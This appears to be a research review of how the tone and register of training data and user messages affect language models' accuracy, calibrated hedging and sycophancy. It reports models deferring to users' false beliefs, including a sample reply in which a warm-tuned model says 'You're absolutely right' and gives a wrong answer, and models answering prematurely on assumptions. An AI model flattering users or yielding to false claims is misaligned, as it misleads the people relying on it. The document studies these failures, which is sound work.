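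An expert's manner might also earn deference without a title, since Mammen and colleagues derived a pattern from writing style that affected how models treated physicians. However, according to Yao and colleagues, Sung Won Kim and Daniel Khashabi found in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) that casual feedback swayed models more than formal criticism did. An assistant could therefore yield more readily to a friend's "hmm, not sure that's right" than to a professor's objection.

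Capitulation is more likely to depend on the fine-tuning dialogues, because it mostly appears during fine-tuning and varies between training recipes. How the speaker in the assistant's role responds to an objection probably matters most. Interview guests usually defend their position, while friends often soften theirs to keep the peace. A model trained on guests' turns might therefore give in less often than one trained on friends' conversations. But base models are trained on plenty of forum arguments and mostly keep their answers after an objection that gives no reason, so exposure to ordinary people's talk isn't enough to make a model give in.

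A model trained on guests would also learn to defend its answers without having the guests' knowledge, so it would resist users even when they were right.

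## What happens when only the tone of the training replies is changed

A fair test of register would change only the wording of the training replies. Researchers can come close by taking one set of replies, rewording each while keeping its content, and fine-tuning copies of the same model on the different versions. If the copies then behave differently, the wording is the most likely cause.

Experiments that change only the tone of the training replies come closest to a causal test of register, although they used chatbot replies rather than transcripts of interviews or phone calls. One group of researchers made the replies friendlier, while others changed the hedges to match the model's knowledge.

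### Assistants that talk like a close friend

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 replies from 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. The requests were split evenly among factual questions, advice, creative writing, programming, requests that ChatGPT had refused, and everything else. The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style while preserving its meaning and facts, then checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals.

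*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the instructions in full. GPT-4o was to write like "someone's closest and most supportive friend". Some instructions concerned feelings, such as offering reassurance and acknowledging the user's emotions. Others concerned register, calling for a "relaxed, conversational, and down-to-earth informal style" with contractions, "we" and the occasional aside, but few fillers like "oh" and "you know". The instructions didn't mention hedging or accepting a user's claims.

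The researchers fine-tuned five already-trained assistants (two Llama models, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o) on the warm replies. They then asked the original and warm versions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. This is well below the "10 to 30" in the study's abstract, but the original models had error rates of only 4% to 35%.

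The researchers also added a sentence to each question in which the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship with the model or said how much the answer mattered. In some tests the user also stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| Added to the question | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
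| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference. In the analysis of false beliefs, the gap was 11 points on questions that included a false belief and 6.8 points on plain questions, so the false belief accounts for only about four of the 11 points. The rest comes from the general loss of accuracy. Because the false belief was part of the question, this tests deference to a claim, not capitulation.

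One of the sample replies in the 2025 version seems to give in to the user, although the question as printed makes no claim. It only asks who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The warm Mistral model apologised for an earlier mix-up, told the user "You're absolutely right", and named John Swinney. The correct answer is Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* suggests two possible reasons for the effect but doesn't test either. People often soften the truth when they want to be kind, so a model may have learned from human writing that warm language and accommodating answers go together. Or raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during preference training. In either case, fine-tuning on warm language could strengthen a link the model had already learned.

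### Did warmth do the damage, or retraining?

Any fine-tuning can harm a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama 8B, lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but an effect of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length.

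In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on a "cold" version of the training data, in which GPT-4o had rewritten the replies to be concise, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower than those of the original models. The cold models were consistently more accurate than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

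This is good evidence that the style of the replies mattered, at least in the two open models. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o because its cold version was trained with a lower learning rate and may have changed less for that reason rather than because of tone.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue that the study lacked the most natural control, a model fine-tuned on the original replies. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as before, and trained two versions of each of three small models, one on the original wording and one on warm wording. These are the percentages of correct answers on three sets of questions that both studies used.

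| Model | Questions | Before fine-tuning | Original wording | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trivia | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medicine | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen3 8B | Misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen3 8B | Trivia | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen3 8B | Medicine | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | Misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 |
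| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | Trivia | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | Medicine | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Training on these conversations lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points with the original wording and 5.9 with the warm wording, so warmth did not add to the average loss. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the long chats in the training data and the single questions in the tests. On trivia, Llama and Qwen each lost four more points with the warm wording than with the original, but DeepSeek scored nine points higher with the warm wording.

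The two studies may both be right, because their controls cover different models. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions only of models with 32 billion parameters or more. Shi and colleagues used models of 7 to 8 billion, which fine-tuning seems to damage more easily, and trained them on far more data. The tests also differed. Ibrahim and colleagues had models answer in their own words, while Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for misconceptions and medicine, which leaves less room for a friendly manner to affect the answer.

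Prompting experiments give Ibrahim and colleagues some support, since a prompt doesn't retrain the model. When they told models to be warm, they found similar but smaller and less consistent losses. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini similar instructions, and its trivia score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. The model scored best on trivia with a prompt that asked for warmth only when the user raised something emotional. But instructions about tone evidently affect more than tone, since the warm prompt raised Llama 8B's score in school mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6% and halved its score in medical reasoning.

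A second experiment by Shi and colleagues also suggests that warmth has a drawback. They collected 4,803 prompts similar to their test prompts and had GPT-4o write two sets of replies. One set was warm throughout, and the other varied in tone with the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support, and firm for prompts likely to elicit sycophancy. Training on the warm replies changed accuracy on trivia, misconceptions and medicine by at most three points. But it made all three models less honest, by 9 to 23 points, on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The models trained on varied tones scored 7 to 29 points higher than the warm ones.

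That honesty test has only 125 questions, and GPT-4o wrote new replies for each version, so the replies may have differed in content as well as tone. The study's sycophancy test is even weaker evidence about warmth. The original models went against the user's stated view only 4% to 6% of the time, so warm training could hardly lower that rate.

The studies also disagree about emotional users. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to trivia questions, the original Llama model's score fell four points and the warm version's fell five, so warmth hardly increased the effect. The clearest harm was to the original model's medical reasoning score, which fell from 43% to 29%. That model sometimes responded to an emotional medical question by suggesting crisis-support services instead of answering.

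### Can warmth be separated from informality?

The friend on the phone is informal but not necessarily warm, and can just say "nah, it's Nouakchott". A letter of condolence can be both warm and formal. Ibrahim and colleagues list informal register among the features they trained, along with empathy, words like "we" and validating language. They acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. A full test would need four versions of every reply, as in this made-up example.

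| | Neutral | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | "The capital is Nouakchott." | "I would be delighted to help. The capital is Nouakchott." |
| **Informal** | "It's Nouakchott." | "Don't worry, we all forget that one! It's Nouakchott." |

The cold replies are closest to the top left and the warm ones to the bottom right. Without the other two versions, the extra errors could come from warmth, informality or the combination.

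The effect of sadness suggests that warmth, rather than casual grammar, causes the mistakes. A habit of comforting people could lead a model to make more mistakes when the user is sad, but there is no obvious reason why contractions and asides would. The suggested link between kindness and softened truths also concerns warmth more than casual grammar. But this evidence is indirect, and Shi and colleagues' weaker results with emotional questions make it less secure.

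Training a model to sound warmer may not always make it more compliant. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that made four models sound warmer while improving their results on safety tests. In three of the four, the patterns of internal activity associated with warmth and compliance overlapped less than after ordinary warmth training, though the paper calls this evidence exploratory. The models' general knowledge declined modestly, and the safety tests don't measure whether a model will accept a user's factual errors.

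These experiments give developers a reason to be careful with training replies that comfort and validate, which are common between friends but rare in news interviews. They don't show that an everyday register makes an assistant less accurate.

### Teaching a model to hedge when its answers disagree

Training replies can also be reworded to change how certain they sound. A model can copy an expert's certainty without having the expert's knowledge, so the hedges have to match the uncertainty of the model being trained. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning.

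They start by asking the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks its words. Another program then checks which answers contradict each other. The model's confidence in an answer $a$ is the share of the other answers, $y_1$ to $y_K$, that are compatible with it:

$$C(a)=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}[\,a\text{ contradicts }y_k\,]$$

The bracket is 1 if the two answers contradict each other and 0 otherwise. With ten answers, each is compared with nine others, so $K=9$.

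Next, they choose a hedge that people usually associate with that level of confidence, according to a review of research on how people interpret such phrases. They either have another model work the hedge into the answer or add it as a short sentence, such as "It is likely." Finally, they fine-tune the model on all ten hedged answers to every question, including the wrong ones, so nobody has to know which answers are right. The model should then keep giving each answer about as often as before, but with a suitable hedge.

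The table shows the hedges and how often one retrained model, OLMo 2 13B, used each of them on test questions.

| Confidence | Hedge | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | Impossible | 33.9% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Almost impossible | 20.3% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | Unlikely | 3.0% |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | Somewhat doubtful | 15.9% |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | Possible | 7.2% |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | Likely | 6.4% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | Quite likely | 3.0% |
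| 0.80 to 0.90 | Very likely | 7.5% |
| 0.90 to 1 | Certain | 1.8% |

The questions came from PopQA, a set of factual questions that this model answers correctly less than a quarter of the time, so frequent doubt is appropriate. But the wording is odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model sometimes replied, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." People don't answer a question by naming someone and then almost ruling them out. A person with the same doubt would say something like "I'm only guessing, but Roger Michell?" The researchers also tried a different list of hedges, which worked slightly better on their measure, so the method doesn't depend on these phrases.

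To score each reply, they had GPT-5 judge how sure it sounded, then compared this with the model's actual confidence. A reply that sounds 95% sure when the model's confidence is 0.60 has a gap of 0.35 and scores 0.65. They averaged the scores at each level of confidence, then combined the averages, so that a model couldn't do well just by sounding sure about easy questions. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means the wording has no relation to the model's confidence.

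| Model | Original | Original, asked to express doubt | Retrained, hedge within the answer | Retrained, hedge added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The original models' wording gave almost no indication of their confidence, and asking them to express doubt helped only a little. Fine-tuning on hedged answers helped much more, especially when the hedge was a natural part of the sentence.

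Retraining lowered OLMo 2 13B's accuracy by between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points on three sets of questions. But the original model was more accurate when asked to express doubt, and the retrained model scored up to 6.9 points lower than that. The scoring may exaggerate this gap, because a reply counted as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere, and a hesitant reply may mention more than one possibility.

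Faithful hedges can still be miscalibrated. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, this method trains it to call that answer certain.

### Penalising the wrong percentage

A model can instead learn confidence from its own record of right and wrong answers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question and state its confidence as a number. They look at the probability $q_c$ that the model gave to each level of confidence $c$ it could have stated, and calculate a penalty:

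$$\text{penalty}=\sum_{c}q_c\,(y-c)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model states percentages, $c$ runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The penalty is small when the model leaned towards high numbers and was right, or towards low numbers and was wrong.

If a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question but always gives its answers 90% confidence, the penalty is $(1-0.9)^2=0.01$ when it is right and $(0-0.9)^2=0.81$ when it is wrong.

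| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

The average penalty is lowest when the model outputs 60%, its true chance of being right. If it outputs 90% half the time and 60% the other half, its average penalty is 0.285, so training pushes it towards 60%. Li and colleagues prove that, whatever the true chance of being right, the best choice is the available number closest to it. The reward adjustment that Leng and colleagues used instead always favours an extreme value.

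ConfTuner requires someone to mark the model's answers, but not to decide how confident it should have been. Training needed only 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and took four minutes on four graphics processors. The researchers also asked the retrained Llama 8B model to express its uncertainty in words and had GPT-4o judge how sure the replies sounded. The table gives the expected calibration error for both.

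| Questions | Numbers, before | Numbers, after | Words, before | Words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Trivia | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| School mathematics | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Implicit reasoning (StrategyQA) | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Misconceptions | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Training on numbers also improved the wording, producing replies like "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". This is evidence that stated percentages and hedges draw on some of the same information. But the wording improved less than the numbers did, and on StrategyQA it got worse.

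The results varied between models. Averaged over the five sets, the error for numbers fell from 0.44 to 0.19 in Ministral 8B, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 in Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's accuracy fell by 0.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the questions.

### Choosing hedges by how they sound

Both of these methods retrain the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and edits its replies afterwards.

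They first built a dictionary of hedges, from "my random guess is" to "without a doubt". A model put each hedge into sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home." Three small language models then rated how sure each sentence sounded, which gave every hedge a range of scores instead of a single number. Two hedges can both sound about 60% sure on average even if readers disagree more about one than the other.

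When the assistant answers a question, the system estimates its confidence, and the most reliable estimate came from how well 20 sampled answers agreed. It then corrects this estimate using the model's past record. If $\mu$ is the original confidence, the corrected value is

$$\mu'=\sigma\bigl(w\cdot\text{logit}(\mu)+b\bigr)$$

where logit turns a probability into log-odds and $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. The researchers find $w$ and $b$ from questions with known answers. Finally, the system picks the five hedges in the dictionary that best match the corrected confidence and has another model rewrite the reply with them in mind.

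With agreement as the estimate, this reduced calibration error by 45% to 59% on average when the correction came from the same set of questions. It worked better than asking the original model to hedge. It also worked better than giving the rewriting model the corrected confidence without suggested hedges, so the dictionary itself helped.

The dictionary is based on language models' ratings of hedges, not people's. The three judges' scores correlated strongly with human ratings (0.85), but their instructions included examples from the same human study that the researchers used to check the scores. That probably made the agreement higher than it would be for unfamiliar phrases.

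| Method | Source of the confidence | Needs known answers? | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Agreement among the model's answers | No | The model |
| ConfTuner | Whether the model's answers were right | Yes | The model |
| Retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration | Usually agreement, corrected by past accuracy | Yes | Only the finished reply |

### Rewriting a radio guest's answer

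These methods suggest a way to turn a broadcast interview into better training data. Suppose the radio guest's answer is "The capital is Nouakchott, on the Atlantic coast." Before using it, a developer asks the model for the capital of Mauritania ten times. Six of the answers are Nouakchott and four are Nouadhibou.

The guest made two claims, which need separate checks. Four of the model's ten answers contradict the claim that the capital is Nouakchott, so the model's confidence in it is 0.60, for which Eikema and colleagues' table gives the hedge "likely". None of the ten contradict the claim that the capital is on the Atlantic coast, because Nouadhibou is on the coast too, so the confidence is 1 and the claim can stay unhedged. The new training reply could be "It's on the Atlantic coast, and it's likely to be Nouakchott." Putting "I think" in front of the guest's original sentence would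 have cast doubt on both claims.

The developer could also take the model's record into account. With the made-up values $w=1$ and $b=-0.6$, a confidence of 0.60 has log-odds of about 0.41, which the correction lowers to −0.19, a probability of 0.45. The hedge then changes from "likely" to "possible". "Likely" reflects how often the model gives this answer, but a user probably cares more about how often such answers turn out to be right, which "possible" reflects.

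The approach fails if the model never generates "Nouakchott". Its confidence is then 0, so the table would produce "It is impossible that the capital is Nouakchott", which would train the model on a falsehood. Eikema and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they hedge answers that the model itself generated. For an expert's answer that the model never generates, "I don't know" would be a better training reply, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

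The developer would also have to repeat the process for every new model, because the right hedge depends on which model is trained on the guest's words, even if the words stay the same.

### New topics, real readers and pushback

Hedges often change meaning from one set of questions to another, so it matters whether these improvements carry over. Eikema and colleagues trained OLMo 2 13B only on PopQA, where it scored 0.78, but it also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets. ConfTuner was more sensitive to the subject of the training questions. Llama's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.04 when Li and colleagues trained it on HotpotQA, but 0.23 when they trained it on school mathematics. For retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration, a correction based on agreement and learned on one set reduced the error on another by 30% to 62% on average.

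Nearly all of these tests used short answers to single questions. At least 98% of the answers that Eikema and colleagues collected contained only one claim, so they didn't split answers into separate claims. A radio guest's answer may contain a dozen claims, and hedging each one would make it very hard to read. Eikema and colleagues list dialogue and longer writing as untested.

None of the three studies tested whether people make better decisions with the reworded answers. On PopQA, the retrained OLMo model called fewer than 2% of its answers certain. Readers who looked up every hedged answer, as people mostly did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, would gain little from asking the model. Other readers might get used to the hedges and start to ignore them, as listeners seem to do in languages where hedging is routine. The hedges are useful only if they help readers tell likely answers from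 unlikely ones, and only a test with readers can show whether they do.

The three studies also didn't test whether a model with better hedges responds well when a user objects. Ideally, it would become more selective about when to change its answer. If a user who is right 70% of the time prefers the other of two possible answers, a model that was 60% sure should switch, while one that was 95% sure should keep its answer. Learning to say "likely" when it is 60% sure doesn't guarantee that the model will do either.

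Training a model directly to resist objections may also make it stop accepting valid corrections, which is the risk that *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) is named for.

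## How real users' messages differ from training dialogues

Rewording the training replies changes only the assistant's half of a dialogue. The user's half has a register too, and real users often send short, incomplete requests. Training dialogues built on well-formed questions give a model few examples of such messages. In several experiments, changing only the form of a message changed the model's answer.

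### What people type

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) automatically classified conversations from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Nearly 80% were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. According to United Nations University's summary of the study, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 49% of messages asked for advice or information, 40% asked the model to do a task, and 11% did neither. About two-thirds of the writing requests involved text the user already had.

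Real users' messages are short. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chose everyday tasks, worked on them with one of 20 models, and privately noted their thoughts. The median user message had 13 tokens, while the models' replies ran to about 561.

Much of what people leave out affects what a good answer would be. One participant asked for help preparing for a trip and got a standard checklist. The participant's notes showed that they were an anxious, inexperienced traveller going to a conference, and that they found the checklist generic. They then asked for a more structured breakdown without mentioning their disappointment. Jin and colleagues found that even leading models had trouble inferring such thoughts from the conversation.

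In older logs, most conversations consist of one message and one reply. The share is more than 60% in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which covers many models. Conversations in newer collections are longer. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study in which people reported on their own chats, 61.5% of conversations had a follow-up. *PersonaForge* (2026) examined 16,000 sessions with AI agents and found a median of 10 user messages per session. These studies cover different people and tools, so they don't show how much habits have changed.

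A follow-up can mean that the first answer failed. Participants in the *MonitrLLM* pilot reported failure in 30% of conversations with follow-ups and 12% of those without, although harder tasks may cause both the follow-ups and the failures. In the *ThoughtTrace* conversations, however, 57% of user messages extended an earlier task and only 2.9% retried one.

Users have also become terser. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that people had chosen to share. The later prompts contained fewer politeness markers and more fragments. The largest change was in the share of prompts that named the action the user wanted, which fell by 14.9 percentage points. One prompt reads "All the code needed for my project transcendence cybernetic ascension", with no verb to say what the model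 should do. The 2025 sample had more prompts from the middle of a conversation, where earlier messages may already have named the task, but the difference was only 4.5 points, too small to explain the drop.

### A host, a friend and a user

Suppose three people ask about a fluttering heart. The wording is made up, but the user's message follows the style of real ones.

- A radio host: "Dr Shah, most of us have felt our heart flutter at some point. When should we worry about it?"
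- A friend on the phone: "It's doing that thing again. Should I ring them, do you think?"
- A user: "heart fluters once a day tests normal do i need smth for strokes"

| | Radio host | Friend | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs the answer | The listeners | The friend | The user |
| Wording | Complete and prepared | Unplanned and vague | A fragment with a typing error |
| Background | Stated for the audience | Known to both speakers | Mostly missing |
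| Usual answer | An explanation of a minute or two | A sentence, then more talk | Several paragraphs at once |

The host's question is general, so Dr Shah can answer it without knowing anyone's medical history. The user's question concerns one person, and the right answer depends on their age, their other conditions and which tests they had. The friend leaves out even more than the user, but the recipient knows what "that thing" is and who to ring. An assistant gets messages as brief as the friend's but lacks the shared history that would make them clear.

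Neither interviews nor phone calls between friends prepare a model well for real users' messages. Interviews would give it practice in answering complete questions at length, but little practice with fragments. Phone calls would include fragments, but the answers would be short and depend on shared memories, and friends seldom ask each other for an essay or a table.

Forum posts are closer in purpose to chatbot messages, but people often write them more carefully. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Reddit post that asks almost the same question about heart flutters and strokes. The writer adds that she is 55 and overweight, takes no drugs, and has normal blood pressure and cholesterol. Someone who may wait hours for a stranger's reply has good reason to include such details at the start, while a chatbot user can add them in the next message.

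### One piece at a time

Models perform worse when users add details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from standard tests into pieces. Another model, playing the user, revealed at most one piece per message.

In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The split version starts with the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready and leaves the melting until the last piece. A model that answers before then might give three hours and later have to abandon that answer.

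Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each format. As a control, they also gave the models all the pieces at once as a list. These are the scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
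| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the models received the instructions one piece at a time. The models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one list, so rewording the instructions to split them explains little of the loss.

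The models mainly became less reliable. A model's score in its best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to offer a complete solution too soon, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then build on their own mistakes. The two reasoning models did no better, and they wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions.

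Repeating all the details in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it scored with the original instructions. Once a conversation has gone wrong, starting a new one with all the details in the first message is probably better.

The newest models in the study date from 2025, and current ones may perform better. Real users also rarely reveal a task in so many small pieces, though two pieces were enough to cause the problem in the two models the researchers checked. In one respect the simulation was easier than real use, because the simulated user always had every necessary detail and stayed on topic.

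Calibration tests on single, complete questions miss this kind of overconfidence. A model can be right to trust its arithmetic but wrong to answer before it knows about the melting. It would do better to ask or to state its assumptions. Interview guests rarely do either, so training on their turns might make premature answers more common. Friends on the phone often ask questions like "wait, which one?" No study here has tested whether a model would pick up the habits of either group.

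### Typing errors, tone and manners

Gourabathina and colleagues tested whether the form of a patient's message affects medical advice. They took 61 cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 Reddit posts, then varied the typing, tone or patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4, answered every version. The researchers checked each reply for advice to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

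Models' answers vary even when the message stays the same, so the researchers measured this variation by asking the original question again, then subtracted it. The table shows the remaining variation in advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful, dramatic wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |
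| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The first two rows are the least certain. A small Llama model rewrote those messages and made them longer, so it may have changed their content as well as their tone. A simple program made the other changes, so their effects are harder to attribute to altered content. Oddly, messages in lower case led to more wrong advice to stay at home than messages with typing errors did. The same Llama model also recorded the advice in each reply, which adds some error to all the results. All four models are now old.

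*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared models with clinicians on cases with the same medical content and found that language style changed the models' treatment recommendations more than the clinicians'. A doctor sometimes should respond to a patient's tone, since a frightened patient may be sicker than the words suggest.

In a second experiment, Gourabathina and colleagues used 1,333 cases written by clinicians, most of them from medical exam questions. Typing errors lowered the models' diagnostic accuracy by 7.0 points when they read the written case and by 6.5 when they learned about it over several turns. Across all the changes the researchers tried, the average losses were almost the same, at 7.5 points for written cases and 7.6 for conversations, although the researchers describe the problem as worse in conversation.

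*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o was less accurate when a prompt stated an outside opinion assertively, and recommends that users hedge and give a complete history. Hedging may make a model less likely to adopt a mistaken opinion, but Gourabathina's results suggest that it can also change the model's advice when the patient offers no opinion.

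Studies disagree about how politeness affects a model's accuracy. Yin and colleagues (2024), whom Šekrst and Karlić quote, found that rude prompts could make models less accurate and that moderate politeness usually worked best, though the ideal level varied with the language and the model. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) found the reverse in GPT-4o, which answered 80.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude. With only 50 questions, that is a difference of two questions. The studies also used different models and tasks. Neither gives users a good reason to change how polite they are, and a host's courtesy is probably not the part of broadcast dialogue that matters most.

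### Questions and assertions

Whether users ask or assert seems to matter far more than whether they say "please". In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) started with 40 yes-or-no questions that have no clear answer, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten assertions, varying how certain the assertion was, whether it affirmed or denied the claim, and whether it began with "I" or "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 prompts, and two models scored each reply for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

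Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while assertions scored higher by 24% of the scale. Sycophancy also rose with the user's certainty, from plain statements to "I believe" to "I am convinced". Opinions in the first person drew more sycophancy than the same opinions attributed to "the user".

Part of the gap between questions and assertions comes from how the researchers measured it. Someone who only asks a question has expressed no opinion for the model to agree with or flatter. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between kinds of assertion. Scores were low overall, with a median of 1. The questions have no correct answer, so the study doesn't show how often models would endorse a false claim.

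Dubois and colleagues then tried turning assertions back into questions before the model answered. This worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model did the rewriting, so the answering model never saw the user's opinion. But a user who wanted comfort or encouragement may get a debate instead.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found that certainty doesn't always increase agreement. He asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as a cat's name or a job offer, and let them answer only yes or no. He asked each question about both options, so a model's preference between them couldn't affect the result.

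| Wording | Average share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |

The tentative "maybe?" drew more agreement than the confident "right?" in 103 of the 106 models. Some of this is reasonable, because a model can agree that Luna *might* be the better choice and say the same of the other name. But the gap was still 21 points when the question was whether to "go with Luna", which leaves less room for agreeing to both names.

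Adding "right?" reduced agreement most in newer models. It raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement by 4 points compared with the plain question but lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's by 28. The drop seems tied to that phrase, though. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the plain question, agreement rose by an average of 24 points and increased in 105 of the 106 models. This fits Dubois and colleagues' finding that stating a view invites agreement. A developer who tested only "right?" might wrongly conclude that a new model was no longer sycophantic.

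Parikh also tested open models at different stages of training. The base models treated "right?" and "maybe?" about the same, but after post-training, all four model families agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". In OLMo 3.1 32B, a stated decision raised agreement by 19 points before preference training and by 42 points after it. These models therefore learned much of their response to a user's tone after pretraining.

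These results suggest one way that broadcast and everyday dialogue could affect deference differently. Hosts mostly ask questions, while friends mostly tell each other things and often get a "yeah" in return. A model trained to answer hosts would see few opinions it could simply endorse. It would also get little practice in disagreeing with users who state a mistaken view as fact. This is an inference, but the rewriting Dubois and colleagues propose makes a user's message more like a host's question, and it reduces sycophancy without retraining.

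### Training on real users' messages

Developers can reduce this difference by training on logged conversations. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, for example, were trained partly on WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. But a model trained on ChatGPT's replies may copy ChatGPT's faults. Keeping the users' messages and writing new replies would avoid this but cost much more.

Another approach is to build artificial users. Researchers often ask an assistant to play the user, but assistants write tidy, cooperative messages. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to produce the user's side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o wrote a brief summary of what the user wanted in each conversation. The new model, UserLM-8b, learned to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation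 where the real user had.

The table compares its messages with those of real users and of GPT-4o playing a user.

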